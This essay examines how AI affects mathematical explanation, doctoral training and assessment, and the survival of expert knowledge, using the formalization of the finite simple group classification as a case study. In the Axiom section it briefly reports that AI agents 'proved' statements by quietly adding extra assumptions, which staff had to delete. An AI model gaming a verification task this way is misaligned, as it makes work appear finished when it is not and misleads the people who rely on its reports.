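If AI could explain its proofs well, it might speed up understanding as well as discovery. Rubinstein's guide is good evidence for this, since 265 pages in two days would be an extraordinary pace for someone writing alone. AI can also write for beginners. For *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (2026), the biologist Casey Dunn had Claude Fable 5.2 build an interactive introduction, which he could do without finding a number theorist willing to help. Readers move a slider to see when an infinite sum settles on a definite value, then switch primes on and off to see how they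 build up the other whole numbers. But a model can learn from the many good introductions to the Riemann hypothesis that people have already written. AI has so far helped people much less with the main estimate, which nobody had ever explained.

Readers also need to know whether an explanation is correct. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one. A computer can therefore verify a theorem while the written explanation gives a different argument, which may be faulty. Someone has to compare the two, which takes much of the expertise that the explanation was supposed to replace.

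A correct explanation can still fail, because people easily mistake a fluent account for their own understanding. Moradifam calls this the illusion of explanatory depth. A reader who has followed the domino proof can quickly check how much they understood by trying the chessboard with straight tiles. AI could set such exercises too, but the reader would still have to do them. Better explanations might cut the time it takes to understand a proof from four weeks to one, but they can't cut it to zero.

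The mathematician Tarik Aougab writes in *Navigating the AI Crisis* (2026) that AI can assert new truths while adding almost nothing to collective understanding. He regards mathematics as something people share with one another. He thinks it is a mistake to ask whether AI explains better than people, because AI by definition can't be better than humans at humans talking to each other. He doesn't object to someone learning a proof from AI and then explaining it to others in a new way.

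Aougab's definition preserves a role for conversation, but it doesn't show that people need conversation to understand a proof. A student who learned a theorem from AI and could explain it, adapt it and see where it fails would understand it as well as any other student. He also argues, more practically, that mathematicians have long treated exposition as second-rate work and trained students badly in it. If people are bad at explaining proofs to one another, more of them will ask AI for explanations instead.

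### What only machines understand

Daniel Litt has compared mathematics that no person understands to a library of unread books. The comparison leaves some hope, because someone may read the books later, but storing a proof doesn't ensure that anyone will recognize what it contains. In a podcast from the investment firm a16z, Litt also discussed what could happen if researchers used AI to avoid thinking instead of to think more deeply.

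Venkatesh tells the story of Kurt Heegner, a high school teacher who in 1952 solved a famous problem posed by Gauss. Mathematicians disregarded the proof until after Heegner's death, and saw that it was essentially right only after others had proved the same result in different ways. His status as an outsider and gaps in the work he relied on counted against him. Venkatesh suspects that his explicit style of calculation, which had gone out of fashion, did too. The proof was neglected even though it was far shorter than 60,000 pages and written by a human for other humans.

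Unlike a library, an AI can use what it stores. In *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, Runge (2026) proposes using a shared public AI system to measure mathematical progress. The system's horizon is the set of theorems, known to people but missing from its knowledge, that it can prove within a given computing budget with at least a chosen probability, such as one half. A new paper would count as progress if adding it to the system's knowledge enlarged the horizon or reduced the computing needed. Journals could then concentrate on helping people understand.

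This is essentially the adaptation test applied to a machine. If an AI that had absorbed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could solve related problems more easily, it would have gained something like understanding, and people could benefit from it without understanding the proof themselves. On Thurston's account, though, even if the horizon expanded forever, mathematics would not progress unless people could think better as a result. Ananyo Bhattacharya, writing in *The Spectator*, says that a mathematical proof is at its best an explanation, and that people who still read Euclid don't do so because they doubt his theorems.

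Whether it is enough for a machine to understand a proof therefore depends on what someone wants from the theorem. An engineer may need only a reliable number. Most of the mathematicians in Thorne's audience had presumably believed the Riemann hypothesis long before November, so they learned little new about the primes from the Lean certificate. They still had to go to a lecture to start learning why the hypothesis was true.

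## How mathematicians are trained, and what AI changes

The mathematicians who came to hear Thorne could follow him because they had trained for years. Students spend much of that training on failed attempts, many of which they can now avoid by asking AI. Whether this speeds up their training or harms it depends on what they would have learned from failing.

### From courses to a thesis

An American doctorate usually begins with a year or two of courses in core subjects such as algebra and analysis, and qualifying exams that students must pass to continue. In *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, Glickenstein (2026) distinguishes the content students learn from this, meaning definitions, theorems and standard proofs, from habits that carry over to any subject, such as noticing which assumption a proof mainly depends on.

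These habits take a long time to form. Glickenstein describes a 2014 study by Shepherd and van de Sande, who watched first-year undergraduates, graduate students and professors read unfamiliar mathematics. The professors more often read symbols for their meaning, noticed when they had stopped understanding, and made up examples as they read. The graduate students did not yet read the way professionals do, even though they had passed many exams.

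After the exams, an adviser typically suggests a modest first problem, perhaps extending a known theorem to a neighboring case. Most of the student's attempts fail, and the adviser explains what each failure means. Mathematicians interviewed by Epoch AI describe students who "try stupid things to solve a problem" and learn from an expert's reaction. Students couldn't learn this from journals, because mathematicians publish only their "best proofs" of their "best theorems." Even prodigies go through this process. Tsimerman had a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a degree at 18, yet Quanta Magazine (2026) headed its account of his university years "Learning To Fail."

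Students also have to learn to choose their own problems. In Quanta Magazine's *What Makes for ‘Good’ Mathematics?*, Tao recalls that as a student he imagined "some sort of council of greybeards" that handed out problems, and he was shocked to find there wasn't one. Finally, students write up several years of results as a thesis and defend it before a committee.

### The first problem

A blog post discussed on Hacker News explains why AI makes it harder to get started in mathematical research. One way to help new doctoral students is to give them a problem that looks fairly easy, but this no longer works if language models can solve easy problems. To contribute anything, a beginner would have to prove something that a model can't.

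A project of Tao's shows how much students' problems overlap with what AI can do. He took more than 4,000 laws of algebra and asked which ones imply which others, which gave about 22 million questions. One is whether an operation that gives the same answer in either order (the commutative law) must also give the same answer however you group three numbers (the associative law). It doesn't have to, because the distance between two numbers is the same in either order, but taking distances with 1, 2 and 3 gives 0 or 2 depending on how you group them. In *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, a talk he gave in May, Tao said a graduate student could settle most of the questions in about an hour each. The best models could already solve 99.9 percent of them.

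Those questions are much smaller than a thesis problem, and AI still fails at many research problems, including most of those that OpenAI posed for its October release. But an adviser can't easily give a student the problems that AI can't solve, because most are far too hard for a beginner, and nobody knows which ones the next model will solve.

*Centaur Math* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that new doctoral students used to ask how they could compete with star researchers such as Avi Wigderson. The answer was that Wigderson has limited time, so they could work on problems he hadn't got to. Students now ask the same question about Claude and ChatGPT, and this answer is much less convincing.

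A small problem has two kinds of value for a student, and AI affects them differently. The first is practice. Tao pointed out in the May talk that one major purpose of a research project, though people rarely state it, is to make its authors better at solving problems. A student can still get this practice from a problem AI could solve, as long as nobody looks up the answer. AI could even help, because an adviser could use it to check that a problem has a solution before a student spends two years on it. But that student would miss the chance to learn when to abandon a hopeless problem.

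The second kind of value, a publication that helps the student get a job, is much harder to preserve, because a journal has little reason to print a result that anyone could get from a model for a few hundred dollars. Students may therefore have to train on problems that don't lead to publications, while competing for jobs with people who spent the same time producing papers.

### Offloading too early

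Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool, as people do with arithmetic and calculators. Koberda calls it productive when it saves drudgery without weakening the skills a person needs to judge the result, and premature when the person would have learned those skills by doing the task. He wants doctoral training to produce "intellectual agency," the ability to understand, judge and direct mathematical work oneself, with or without AI.

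An expert may lose little by giving AI a calculation that a student would learn from doing. In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), a recording of a public conversation in March, Tao says he gives AI a minor step when he thinks he knows how to prove it but can't be bothered with the calculation. He has done hundreds of such calculations and would probably notice a wrong answer. A first-year student who hands over the same step also saves time, but doesn't learn to recognize a wrong answer.

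It doesn't follow that students should do everything by hand. Koberda grants that some of the difficulty in learning mathematics builds skill and some only wastes time. Aougab says he can't remember when his research last required him to solve a differential equation exactly, but that practicing this helped him develop as a mathematician. Some students have told him that their advisers want them to stop studying the old way and adapt completely to AI. He thinks this is as misguided as it would have been to stop teaching integration when the program Mathematica came out. He reminds students that their advisers know no more than they do about learning mathematics in a world with AI.

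Difficulty that helps mathematicians learn can be very unpleasant at the time. In his essay *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) reproduces a page from a Jean Bourgain paper that he covered with frustrated notes when he was young. Struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought, and he later sought them out. He worries that AI can polish a proof until the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones, so readers no longer know where to slow down.

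Students can't easily tell which difficulties are useful, because recognizing them takes some of the skill they don't have yet. Koberda expects the right balance to vary between people and career stages, and says that finding it will probably take evidence and years of experience.

### Trials with and without AI

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this at a high school in Turkey and reported it in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024). Nearly a thousand students had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practiced, and then they took an exam without help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three kinds of practice.

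| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with books and notes | Exam score, compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| A tutor version that gave hints instead of answers | 127% higher | About the same |

Students with the ordinary chatbot often just asked it for the answer, and they didn't think they had learned less. Students with the tutor version, for which teachers had supplied solutions and common mistakes, avoided the harm to learning, but their very large advantage in practice had disappeared by the exam. Practice scores were therefore a very poor guide to learning in both groups.

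Three longer randomized trials of AI tutors, reported in 2026, produced conflicting results. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* reports that eight weeks of teacher-led sessions with Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That gain would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, and it is more than a typical year's progress there. Google was testing its own product, which is a reason to want a replication.

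Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* describes 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the Khan Academy website with an AI tutor. The gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor, which students seldom used. Liu and colleagues' *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* covers courses taught by 30 instructors at an American university. Among sections of the same course, access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile.

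The trials differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. But a teacher led the sessions in the most successful trial, and the tutor that withheld answers in the Turkish trial did no harm. Both results fit Koberda's distinction, since students in both had to do more of the work themselves.

### How far school results carry over to doctoral students

None of these trials included doctoral students, and a good trial of doctoral students would be difficult to run. To detect an effect of d standard deviations reliably, a simple trial needs about 16/d² students in each group. For an effect as large as the one in Sierra Leone, that is roughly 240 with AI and 240 without, or nearly a quarter of the 2,000 people who complete a mathematics or statistics doctorate in the United States each year. The researchers would then have to wait several years and find a way to measure how good a mathematician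 each student had become.

A small trial of software developers is closer in some respects. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 people, most of them junior engineers, learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without one. People who asked the assistant to explain things did much better than people who had it write the code, but this comparison is weaker because participants chose how to use the assistant, and the more curious ones may have learned more anyway.

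Experts can also lose skills they already have. A 2025 study of clinics in Poland found that experienced doctors detected precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI. Afterwards, when the same doctors worked without AI, the rate was 22.4 percent. Other changes at the clinics could explain some of this, and looking for growths on a screen isn't much like proving theorems. Still, professors shouldn't assume that handing work to AI is harmless once their training is over.

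Doctoral students have some advantages over schoolchildren. They chose the subject, and they know enough to question a wrong answer. Stronger students gained most in Sierra Leone, which is mildly encouraging for doctoral students. But the Turkish students took an exam the same day, which exposed the problem, whereas a doctoral student who has relied on AI to think for them may not find out for years. The chatbot in Turkey gave a correct answer only about half the time, so its errors probably caused some of the harm. Today's AI makes fewer errors, which also gives students less reason to check its answers.

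The school trials are good evidence that students can do better work with AI while learning less. But they can't show how large this effect is for thesis students, or whether six years of access to a patient expert would outweigh it.

### What a thesis shows about its author

Teachers of undergraduates already see a gap between the work students hand in and what they can do alone. Tao said in March that his students' homework scores were rising and their in-person scores were falling, though he had no hard data and wouldn't call it a collapse. It seemed to him that the weakest students use AI to reach a middling level, while the strongest tend to avoid it for fear of losing their skills.

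A thesis used to be more reliable evidence of understanding than homework, because it was very hard to write a good one without understanding the material. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) says mathematicians have long used some of their goals as proxies for others. People who developed new theories could also think like mathematicians and train students, so nobody had to ask which of these they were rewarding. Koberda argues that readers can no longer infer much about a person from the existence of a theorem they present, even if that person never used AI, because readers usually can't tell whether they did.

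The size of the loss depends on how many people who couldn't have written a good thesis can now produce one. Suppose half the candidates for a postdoc are ready to do research on their own. If a fraction r of those candidates have a strong thesis, and a fraction s of the others do too, the chance that someone with a strong thesis is ready is

r ÷ (r + s).

The percentages in the table are invented. The last row assumes that 85 percent of the ready candidates and 15 percent of the others would pass a demanding oral exam.

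| Evidence | Ready candidates who have it | Other candidates who have it | Chance that a candidate with it is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong thesis, before AI | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Strong thesis, with AI available | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Strong thesis with AI available, and a pass in the oral exam | 81% | 12% | 87% |

In the second row, a committee learns almost nothing from a strong thesis, since half the candidates were ready to begin with. A weak thesis would still count heavily against a candidate. An oral exam restores most of the lost information, but a university can rarely examine every applicant for a job. If 300 people apply for a post and three professors question each of them for an hour, the exams take 900 hours of the professors' time. Committees will therefore keep choosing shortlists from written work, the evidence that AI has weakened most.

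Tao observes in his essay that mathematicians built their hiring and promotion criteria for a time when proofs were scarce. Koberda would like committees to ask what a candidate has helped other mathematicians understand. But he recognizes that judgment and taste are harder to check than a list of theorems, so famous professors could end up deciding who has them, and candidates without a powerful patron would suffer. A count of theorems was a crude measure, but a student from an obscure university could do well on it.

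### Asking the author

Koberda and Glickenstein want the thesis defense to become a more serious test. Examiners might change an assumption and ask what fails, have the student rebuild part of an argument, or ask which lemma is most important to the proof. A student could use AI to rehearse, but anyone who rehearsed well enough to answer unexpected questions would have learned much of the mathematics.

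Tao suggests a similar test for published research, that nobody should publish a result unless they can show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He told a Stanford audience in May that a solution should be judged by whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions, according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* (2026). Bubeck said at the same meeting that people might soon outsource thinking, but not understanding: "You have to do the understanding for yourself."

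One objection to oral exams is that they favor people who speak fluently and confidently. Koberda acknowledges that personality, language, disability and discomfort under pressure can affect performance, and he cites the writer A. Sathi's warning that live tests may reward charisma and speed over depth. In the table, 15 percent of the ready candidates with strong theses fail the oral exam. If the candidates who fail are mainly shy people, or some of the many doctoral students working in a second language, the exam is unfair even though it is accurate on average.

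Departments can reduce the problem and still keep the oral exam. They could give students an hour alone with the questions before answering, let them write on a board or on paper, or hold several short conversations instead of one long one. Koberda wants supervised or extended alternatives where appropriate, and he would never let a single oral exam be decisive. These changes take more staff time, which a small doctoral program can probably spare, but twenty minutes with each of 200 calculus students would take 67 hours.

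### Working with AI and without it

Tao thinks teachers should restrict AI quite tightly when training young mathematicians, because "the goal of training a mathematician is not achieved by producing correct homework." Koberda proposes two modes of work. In independent mode, students work without AI whenever the purpose is to develop or test an ability that AI could replace. In augmented mode, they may use it as aggressively as they like. Students could also combine the modes on one problem, trying it alone first and using AI later.

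Glickenstein would keep AI out of qualifying exams and devote perhaps 20 to 30 percent of the questions to judgment. One of his examples gives students the false claim in analysis that if a sequence of functions approaches a limit at every point, and the areas under their graphs approach the area under the limit, then the functions approach the limit uniformly, meaning at a common rate at every point. A student might refute this with the functions x, x², x³ and so on, for x from 0 up to but not including 1. At each point the powers shrink toward 0, and so do the areas, which are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. But however high the power, some x close enough to 1 still gives a value above 1/2. The student must then state a similar theorem that is true. Such questions probably test understanding better than asking for a memorized proof, though Glickenstein notes that there is little evidence about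 which kinds of qualifying exam work best.

It is easy to keep AI out of an exam room but practically impossible to keep it out of several years of research, and students who follow the rules may be at a disadvantage. In the earlier example, a postdoc produced 50 results a year with AI and 20 without it, so someone who used it half the time would produce 35. Real students publish far less than this, but a hiring committee that counts papers will care about the ratio. The survey respondent who avoids AI and fears falling behind classmates is right about the incentives.

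A department can't solve this alone, because its graduates compete for jobs with everyone else's. Hiring committees could help by reading two or three papers from each candidate and ignoring the rest, so that additional papers brought no advantage. This would work only if most committees did it, and they would still have to question shortlisted candidates about those papers.

### Exposition and group research

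Another proposal is to give more weight to exposition. Koberda's model thesis would contain original mathematics and explain where the problem came from, which approaches failed, what other mathematicians should learn from the result, and which tasks the student gave to AI. Aougab recommends that students write up lecture notes for others and run seminars where they can speak without fear of judgment. Many graduate programs have taught these skills badly, so the reform would be worthwhile even without AI.

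Written exposition, though, has the same weakness as written proof when used to test students. Glickenstein discloses that an AI model drafted prose for his paper, which he then checked and revised. A reader couldn't have told this from the text. A history of failed attempts is a little harder to fake, because an examiner can ask about the details. Teaching a class or running a seminar is even better evidence, because the audience asks questions.

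Departments could also set up something like a science laboratory, where groups of students work with AI on a large problem. Tao describes a small version of this at Harvard, where a professor had a class write a prompt to help an AI pass the course's final exam. One team created test problems, another wrote prompts, a third graded the output and a fourth coordinated the work. The AI got about 50 percent on an old exam, and Tao says the students learned a lot. He also values the Polymath projects, which solved problems through open blog discussions long before modern AI, because they let graduate students watch experts run into dead ends.

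A laboratory would prepare students for how mathematicians may soon do research, and let them attempt problems that no student could attempt alone. But students might mainly learn to manage AI, as the researchers at Argonne learned about their theorem prover instead of the mathematics. Koberda insists that intellectual agency is not a manager's skill, because a person can't judge a field's problems without knowing it from the inside. A laboratory therefore suits the later years of a doctorate better than the first.

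### What departments have adopted

Universities have mostly changed their rules, and Glickenstein's review gives a good sample.

| University | Work covered | Rule on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notre Dame (mathematics) | Graduate comprehensive exams, theses | Forbids AI-generated content without specific approval, and requires students to disclose approved use |
| Oxford (mathematics) | Master's dissertations | Allows help with literature searches, code, grammar and ideas, but forbids substantial AI writing and AI interpretations of mathematics |
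| Northwestern (mathematics) | Graduate courses | Allows AI as a study aid, but students must write homework in their own words and check it |
| Georgia | Theses and dissertations | Forbids AI unless the student's committee authorizes it |
| Illinois State | Theses, comprehensive exams | Requires students to tell their committee about all AI use |
| Arizona State | Final projects and theses | Leaves the decision to the student's committee |

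Some of these rules predate recent advances in AI. Georgia's dates from 2024, when the main risks of a committee allowing AI were bad prose and invented references. Under the same rule, a committee can now allow a system that might prove the main theorem. The Leiden Declaration, a set of recommendations on AI that the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, also asks mathematicians to disclose which tools they use.

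Glickenstein cites a criticism that applies to most of these policies, from Corbin and colleagues, who distinguish rules that rely on students to comply from changes to the assessment itself. A ban on AI-written proofs is such a rule, and it works only if students obey it or someone can catch those who don't. Glickenstein advises against relying on AI-detection software. An oral exam changes the assessment, because a student who doesn't understand the thesis will struggle whether or not anyone broke a rule. Most doctoral programs already have a thesis defense, so they could make this change by asking harder questions and being willing to fail students.

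That willingness may be the hardest part, because by the time of the defense a student has spent nearly six years in the program and the adviser has usually approved the thesis. A department that wants the exam to matter would have to hold one much earlier, perhaps after the first research problem, when a student who has relied too much on AI still has time to recover.

Some advisers doubt that they should be training students at all. Koberda reports that Tsimerman stopped taking graduate students because he worried that a conventional project begun now could prepare students for a career that may no longer exist in a recognizable form. If many others did the same, new students would struggle to find advisers, even in departments that had redesigned their exams well.

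## How mathematical knowledge is lost when experts are not replaced

If advisers stop taking students, a field can continue for years with the people it already has. Its papers stay in libraries, but they contain only part of what the experts know, and the rest can be lost when those experts retire or die.

### What written proofs leave out

A published proof omits the failed attempts that advisers explain to their students, and it doesn't distinguish routine steps from those where mistakes are easy to make. Someone who wants to extend the theorem needs to know which methods are worth trying and which steps fail when an assumption changes slightly. They may also need to know that a lemma in a well-known paper is false as stated. Specialists often know about such errors and how to get around them, even though no one has published a correction.

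Runge writes that books and papers contain mathematics but "contain it cold," and compares an expert to a museum curator who can tell visitors which doors lead nowhere. Experts pass on this kind of knowledge mostly in conversation, partly because people will privately voice doubts about a colleague's paper that they wouldn't put in print. An expert also may not think to mention a pitfall until a student is about to run into it.

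Other sciences have the same problem. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. He found none that had succeeded using published articles alone. Every successful group had been in contact with people who had already built one.

### A list of all the finite simple groups

The best-known example in mathematics is a theorem about symmetry. A cube has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same. Doing one after another gives another of the 24, and each can be undone. Mathematicians call such a collection a group. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes, and the classification of finite simple groups lists all the simple ones. Each belongs to one of four types:

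- cyclic groups with a prime number of elements, such as the five rotations of a regular pentagon;
- alternating groups, which consist of the rearrangements of five or more objects that take an even number of swaps;
- groups of Lie type, which come in 16 infinite families built over finite number systems;
- 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups, the largest of which is the Monster, with about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

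The hard part was proving that the list is complete. Remmert and Waldecker explain the strategy in *Big mathematics* (2026), a history of the project. Suppose some simple group isn't on the list, and let G be the smallest such group. Every simple group smaller than G is then on the list, which severely limits G's internal structure. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that G must contain an involution, an element that has no overall effect when applied twice. Group theorists could then study the elements that commute with an involution and use them to identify G. In each case they had to show that G was on the list after all, and a single case could take hundreds of pages.

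More than 100 mathematicians wrote the proof, in about 500 articles totaling between 10,000 and 15,000 pages. From 1972, Daniel Gorenstein of Rutgers coordinated the work, dividing it into cases and tracking who was doing what. Much of the information spread by word of mouth. At a workshop in 1960, Gerhard Pazderski, who worked in East Germany, heard Thompson lecture on early work toward the 1963 theorem, long before it appeared in print. Remmert and Waldecker think that without such meetings the information would have reached far fewer people.

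Michael Aschbacher, one of the main contributors to the classification of the finite simple groups, dated the end of the project to the summer of 1980. But he also noted, in *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, that at least another thousand pages had yet to be published. Part of the missing material concerned the "quasithin" groups, a case that group theorists realized needed a lot of difficult work. Aschbacher and Stephen Smith finally published a 1,221-page proof in 2004. For more than twenty years, other mathematicians cited a theorem whose proof had a large gap, and they had to ask a specialist to find out how serious it was.

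### Four experts and a rewrite

In 2015 Scientific American reported that perhaps only four living people understood the entire proof of the classification of finite simple groups: Michael Aschbacher, Stephen Smith, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon. They were between 66 and 71. "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget," Smith said. Solomon doubted that anyone had read the whole proof.

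The experts had few successors because many mathematicians regarded the classification as done, and young mathematicians make their names by proving something new. Others could use the result without reading the proof, and Solomon complained that most people did. The rewards for new results drew a hundred people into the field in the 1970s but gave hardly anyone a reason to stay and maintain the proof.

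Gorenstein had foreseen the problem. In the early 1980s he persuaded Lyons and Solomon to help him write a second version of the proof that would set out the logic clearly, remove duplication and spare later generations from reinventing the arguments. In *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015), Solomon says a major purpose was to have the complete proof roughly in one place and accessible to people. Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before the first volume appeared. The original plan was for 3,000 to 4,000 pages, but by 2015 Solomon expected 6,000 to 7,000. The tenth volume came out in 2023, and the series is still unfinished.

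Rewriting the proof trained people as well as preserving the argument. Inna Capdeboscq had taken a class from Solomon and loved the subject. He asked her to help with some missing pieces, and she became one of the few younger mathematicians to master large parts of the proof.

### The computer-checked version

Formalizing the proof had long looked impossible. Microsoft's *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim* describes how Georges Gonthier's team completed a formal proof of Feit and Thompson's theorem in 2012. That covered 255 pages of the original and took 15 people six years. A Lean user wrote in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024) that getting humans to formalize the entire classification of finite simple groups would be hopeless, but that AI might soon do a decent job.

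A group at Tsinghua University in Beijing made the first big advance. Between January and August 2026, its system, described in *FormaTheoria* (2026), formalized Feit and Thompson's theorem and three others that build on it, producing about 994,000 lines of Lean. A member of the team said in September that the full classification was still a very long way off (韩, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, 2026).

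Axiom Math finished it the next month. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The staff began with a plan of 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, according to *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心. Early on, agents often "proved" statements by adding extra assumptions, and the staff had to delete tens of thousands of lines that relied on them. On October 13 the agents wrote code all day but completed only one milestone, so the staff broke the remaining problems into smaller pieces.

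The agents also found mistakes in the published proof. Most were minor, such as typographical errors, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the literature. Aschbacher and Smith's work on quasithin groups included a lemma that two quantities were equal, but the agents found a group for which one was 1 when the equation required 2. Replacing the equation with an inequality fixed the lemma, but later steps that had used the equation needed new arguments.

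The most serious mistake was in John Walter's 1986 proof of the unbalanced group theorem. This theorem lists the groups in which a certain odd-sized piece of the set of elements that commute with one involution isn't contained in the corresponding piece of the whole group. Walter applied an operation to groups in a particular family and assumed that the results stayed in the family, but the agents found a case where they don't. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem and the classification that depends on it are true, but the published proof was wrong.

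To repair it, Axiom consulted Lyons, now about 81, and Solomon, about 77. The key idea came from a theory Solomon published in 1976, which the agents used to prove a new theorem that filled the gap. Axiom's own mathematicians later found a shorter repair that used the original methods, without the new theorem.

### What the formal proof preserved

*Scientific American* warned that, without an accessible proof, future mathematicians would have to trust the theorem blindly or prove it again from scratch. They no longer face that choice, because a computer can check every step, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* maps the proof and lists 715 papers and books. Anyone who doubts a result can see exactly what depends on it. Axiom has also promised to publish its long list of errata, which would put into writing one kind of knowledge specialists usually keep in their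 heads.

Formalization even exposed a mistake by Walter that the experts had missed. It had been in print for forty years, during which many of the people who built the proof were alive and talking to each other. Conversation is therefore not a reliable way to catch errors, although Solomon's confidence that the theorem would stand was justified.

The Lean files are much less useful for learning the subject. Someone who read one line per second for eight hours a day would need about four years to finish them, and could then check the proof but not necessarily explain it. The experts were still useful in the repair of Walter's argument, because they could suggest where to look when the known route failed. Axiom evidently thought it worth asking Solomon, though his theory was in the literature, so the agents might eventually have found it without him, and the shorter route suggests that the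 project didn't depend on it.

The formal proof may also make it harder to recruit successors. If young mathematicians already thought of the classification as finished, 43 million verified lines give them even less reason to work on a readable version. But the proof map could also attract people by letting them study one part without worrying about errors in the rest. It is too early to know which effect is stronger.

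### Invariant theory and Freedman's discs

Invariant theory lost its experts even though its literature was in good order. It studies expressions that don't change when the variables do. If you replace x by x + y in

ax² + bxy + cy²,

you get

ax² + (2a + b)xy + (a + b + c)y².

The coefficients are different, but the quantity b² − 4ac is the same for both. Nineteenth-century mathematicians spent decades calculating such invariants for more complicated formulas. In 1890 David Hilbert proved that, for each type of formula, a finite number of invariants generate all the others. Many mathematicians later said he had killed the subject by solving its main problem.

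The sociologist Charles Fisher, in *The death of a mathematical theory* (1966), disputed the explanation that Hilbert's theorem ended invariant theory, since people went on publishing on invariants for decades afterwards. In a second article (1967), he examined the last specialists' careers and argued that the subject faded because they trained so few successors. Some worked where there were hardly any research students, and promising students moved to other subjects. Emmy Noether, for example, wrote her thesis on invariants under Paul Gordan, the leading specialist, but became famous for a much more abstract kind of algebra.

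A reviewer of Fisher's 1966 article complained that it contained no sociology, which Fisher had saved for the later paper, and that it misunderstood the subject on many essential points. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since students may have stayed away because Hilbert had made the old calculations look pointless. Still, Fisher was right to ask who was left to teach the subject, a question that histories of theorems tend to leave out.

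Michael Freedman's work on four-dimensional spaces was nearly lost in a similar way. In 1981 he proved the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which implies that a closed four-dimensional space with the same basic pattern of loops and holes as a sphere can be stretched into one, and in 1986 he won a Fields Medal for it. The main step was the disc embedding theorem, whose proof builds an infinitely complicated object and shows that it is an ordinary thickened disc. The proof relied on techniques from an older school of topology that was going out of fashion, and the published version was very hard to follow for anyone who hadn't learned them from an expert. Few topologists could explain the proof, even though they used the theorem constantly.

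In 2013 Freedman lectured on the proof by video from California to the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in Bonn. Younger topologists worked through the lectures, filled in details and asked questions, and in 2021 they published *The Disc Embedding Theorem*, a book of nearly 500 pages. This took eight years even though Freedman was alive and willing to help. Without him, they would have had to guess what he meant where the original paper was unclear.

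### What students lost when professors were dismissed

These cases show that knowledge can depend on a few people, but not how much students lose when good teachers leave. In *Quality Matters* (2010), the economist Fabian Waldinger measured that loss using the Nazi dismissals of professors. A law of April 1933 forced German universities to dismiss professors who were Jewish or whom the regime considered politically unreliable. Within two years, the universities dismissed about 18 percent of their mathematics professors. Göttingen, one of the world's leading departments, lost more than half of its professors, while many other departments lost none.

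Waldinger followed nearly 700 people who earned mathematics doctorates in Germany between the early 1920s and 1938. To separate the effect of good departments from the tendency of good students to choose them, he compared how students' results changed after 1933 in departments that had lost professors and in departments that hadn't. He measured a department's quality by how often other researchers cited its professors' work. An increase of one standard deviation in quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points, and added 6.3 lifetime citations on average.

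The books stayed in the libraries when the professors left, so this is good evidence that students got something from people that they couldn't get from texts. It doesn't prove that they were missing unwritten mathematical knowledge, because a famous adviser also writes influential letters and knows which journals to try, and students whose adviser had fled the country may have had political difficulties of their own.

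In a later paper, Waldinger found that professors who kept their jobs didn't become less productive when their colleagues left, so the harm fell mainly on students. In another, he compared the effects of the dismissals and wartime bombing on mathematics, physics and chemistry departments. Losing 10 percent of a department's scientists lowered its output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect lasted for decades. Losing 10 percent of its buildings lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and departments recovered. Many of the dismissed mathematicians went on teaching in America and elsewhere, so mathematics as a whole lost much less knowledge than the German departments did.

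### Is there a point of no return?

Koberda and Kontorovich disagree about how likely a break in training is, but both accept that mathematics might never recover from one.

If researchers need some knowledge that only other researchers can give them, each expert must train at least one successor, on average, for a field to keep its size. This is harder in a very small field, because experts have no seminar to send students to and few colleagues who could hire those students. So once a field falls below some threshold, it keeps shrinking, and when the last expert dies, nobody can learn the subject from the texts. Ecologists have found the same pattern in animals that become too scarce to find mates.

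A simple rule shows how this could work. Suppose that n experts train

n × 2n ÷ (n + 50)

successors in each generation. With exactly 50 experts, each trains one successor. The rule and its threshold of 50 are invented.

| Generation | Field starting with 60 experts | Field starting with 40 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 |
| 1 | 65 | 36 |
| 2 | 74 | 30 |
| 3 | 89 | 22 |
| 4 | 113 | 13 |
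| 5 | 157 | 6 |

The two fields start only 20 people apart, but one grows and the other nearly disappears. If even some of the early-career mathematicians who now think they are less likely to stay do leave, many small fields could fall below such a threshold at about the same time.

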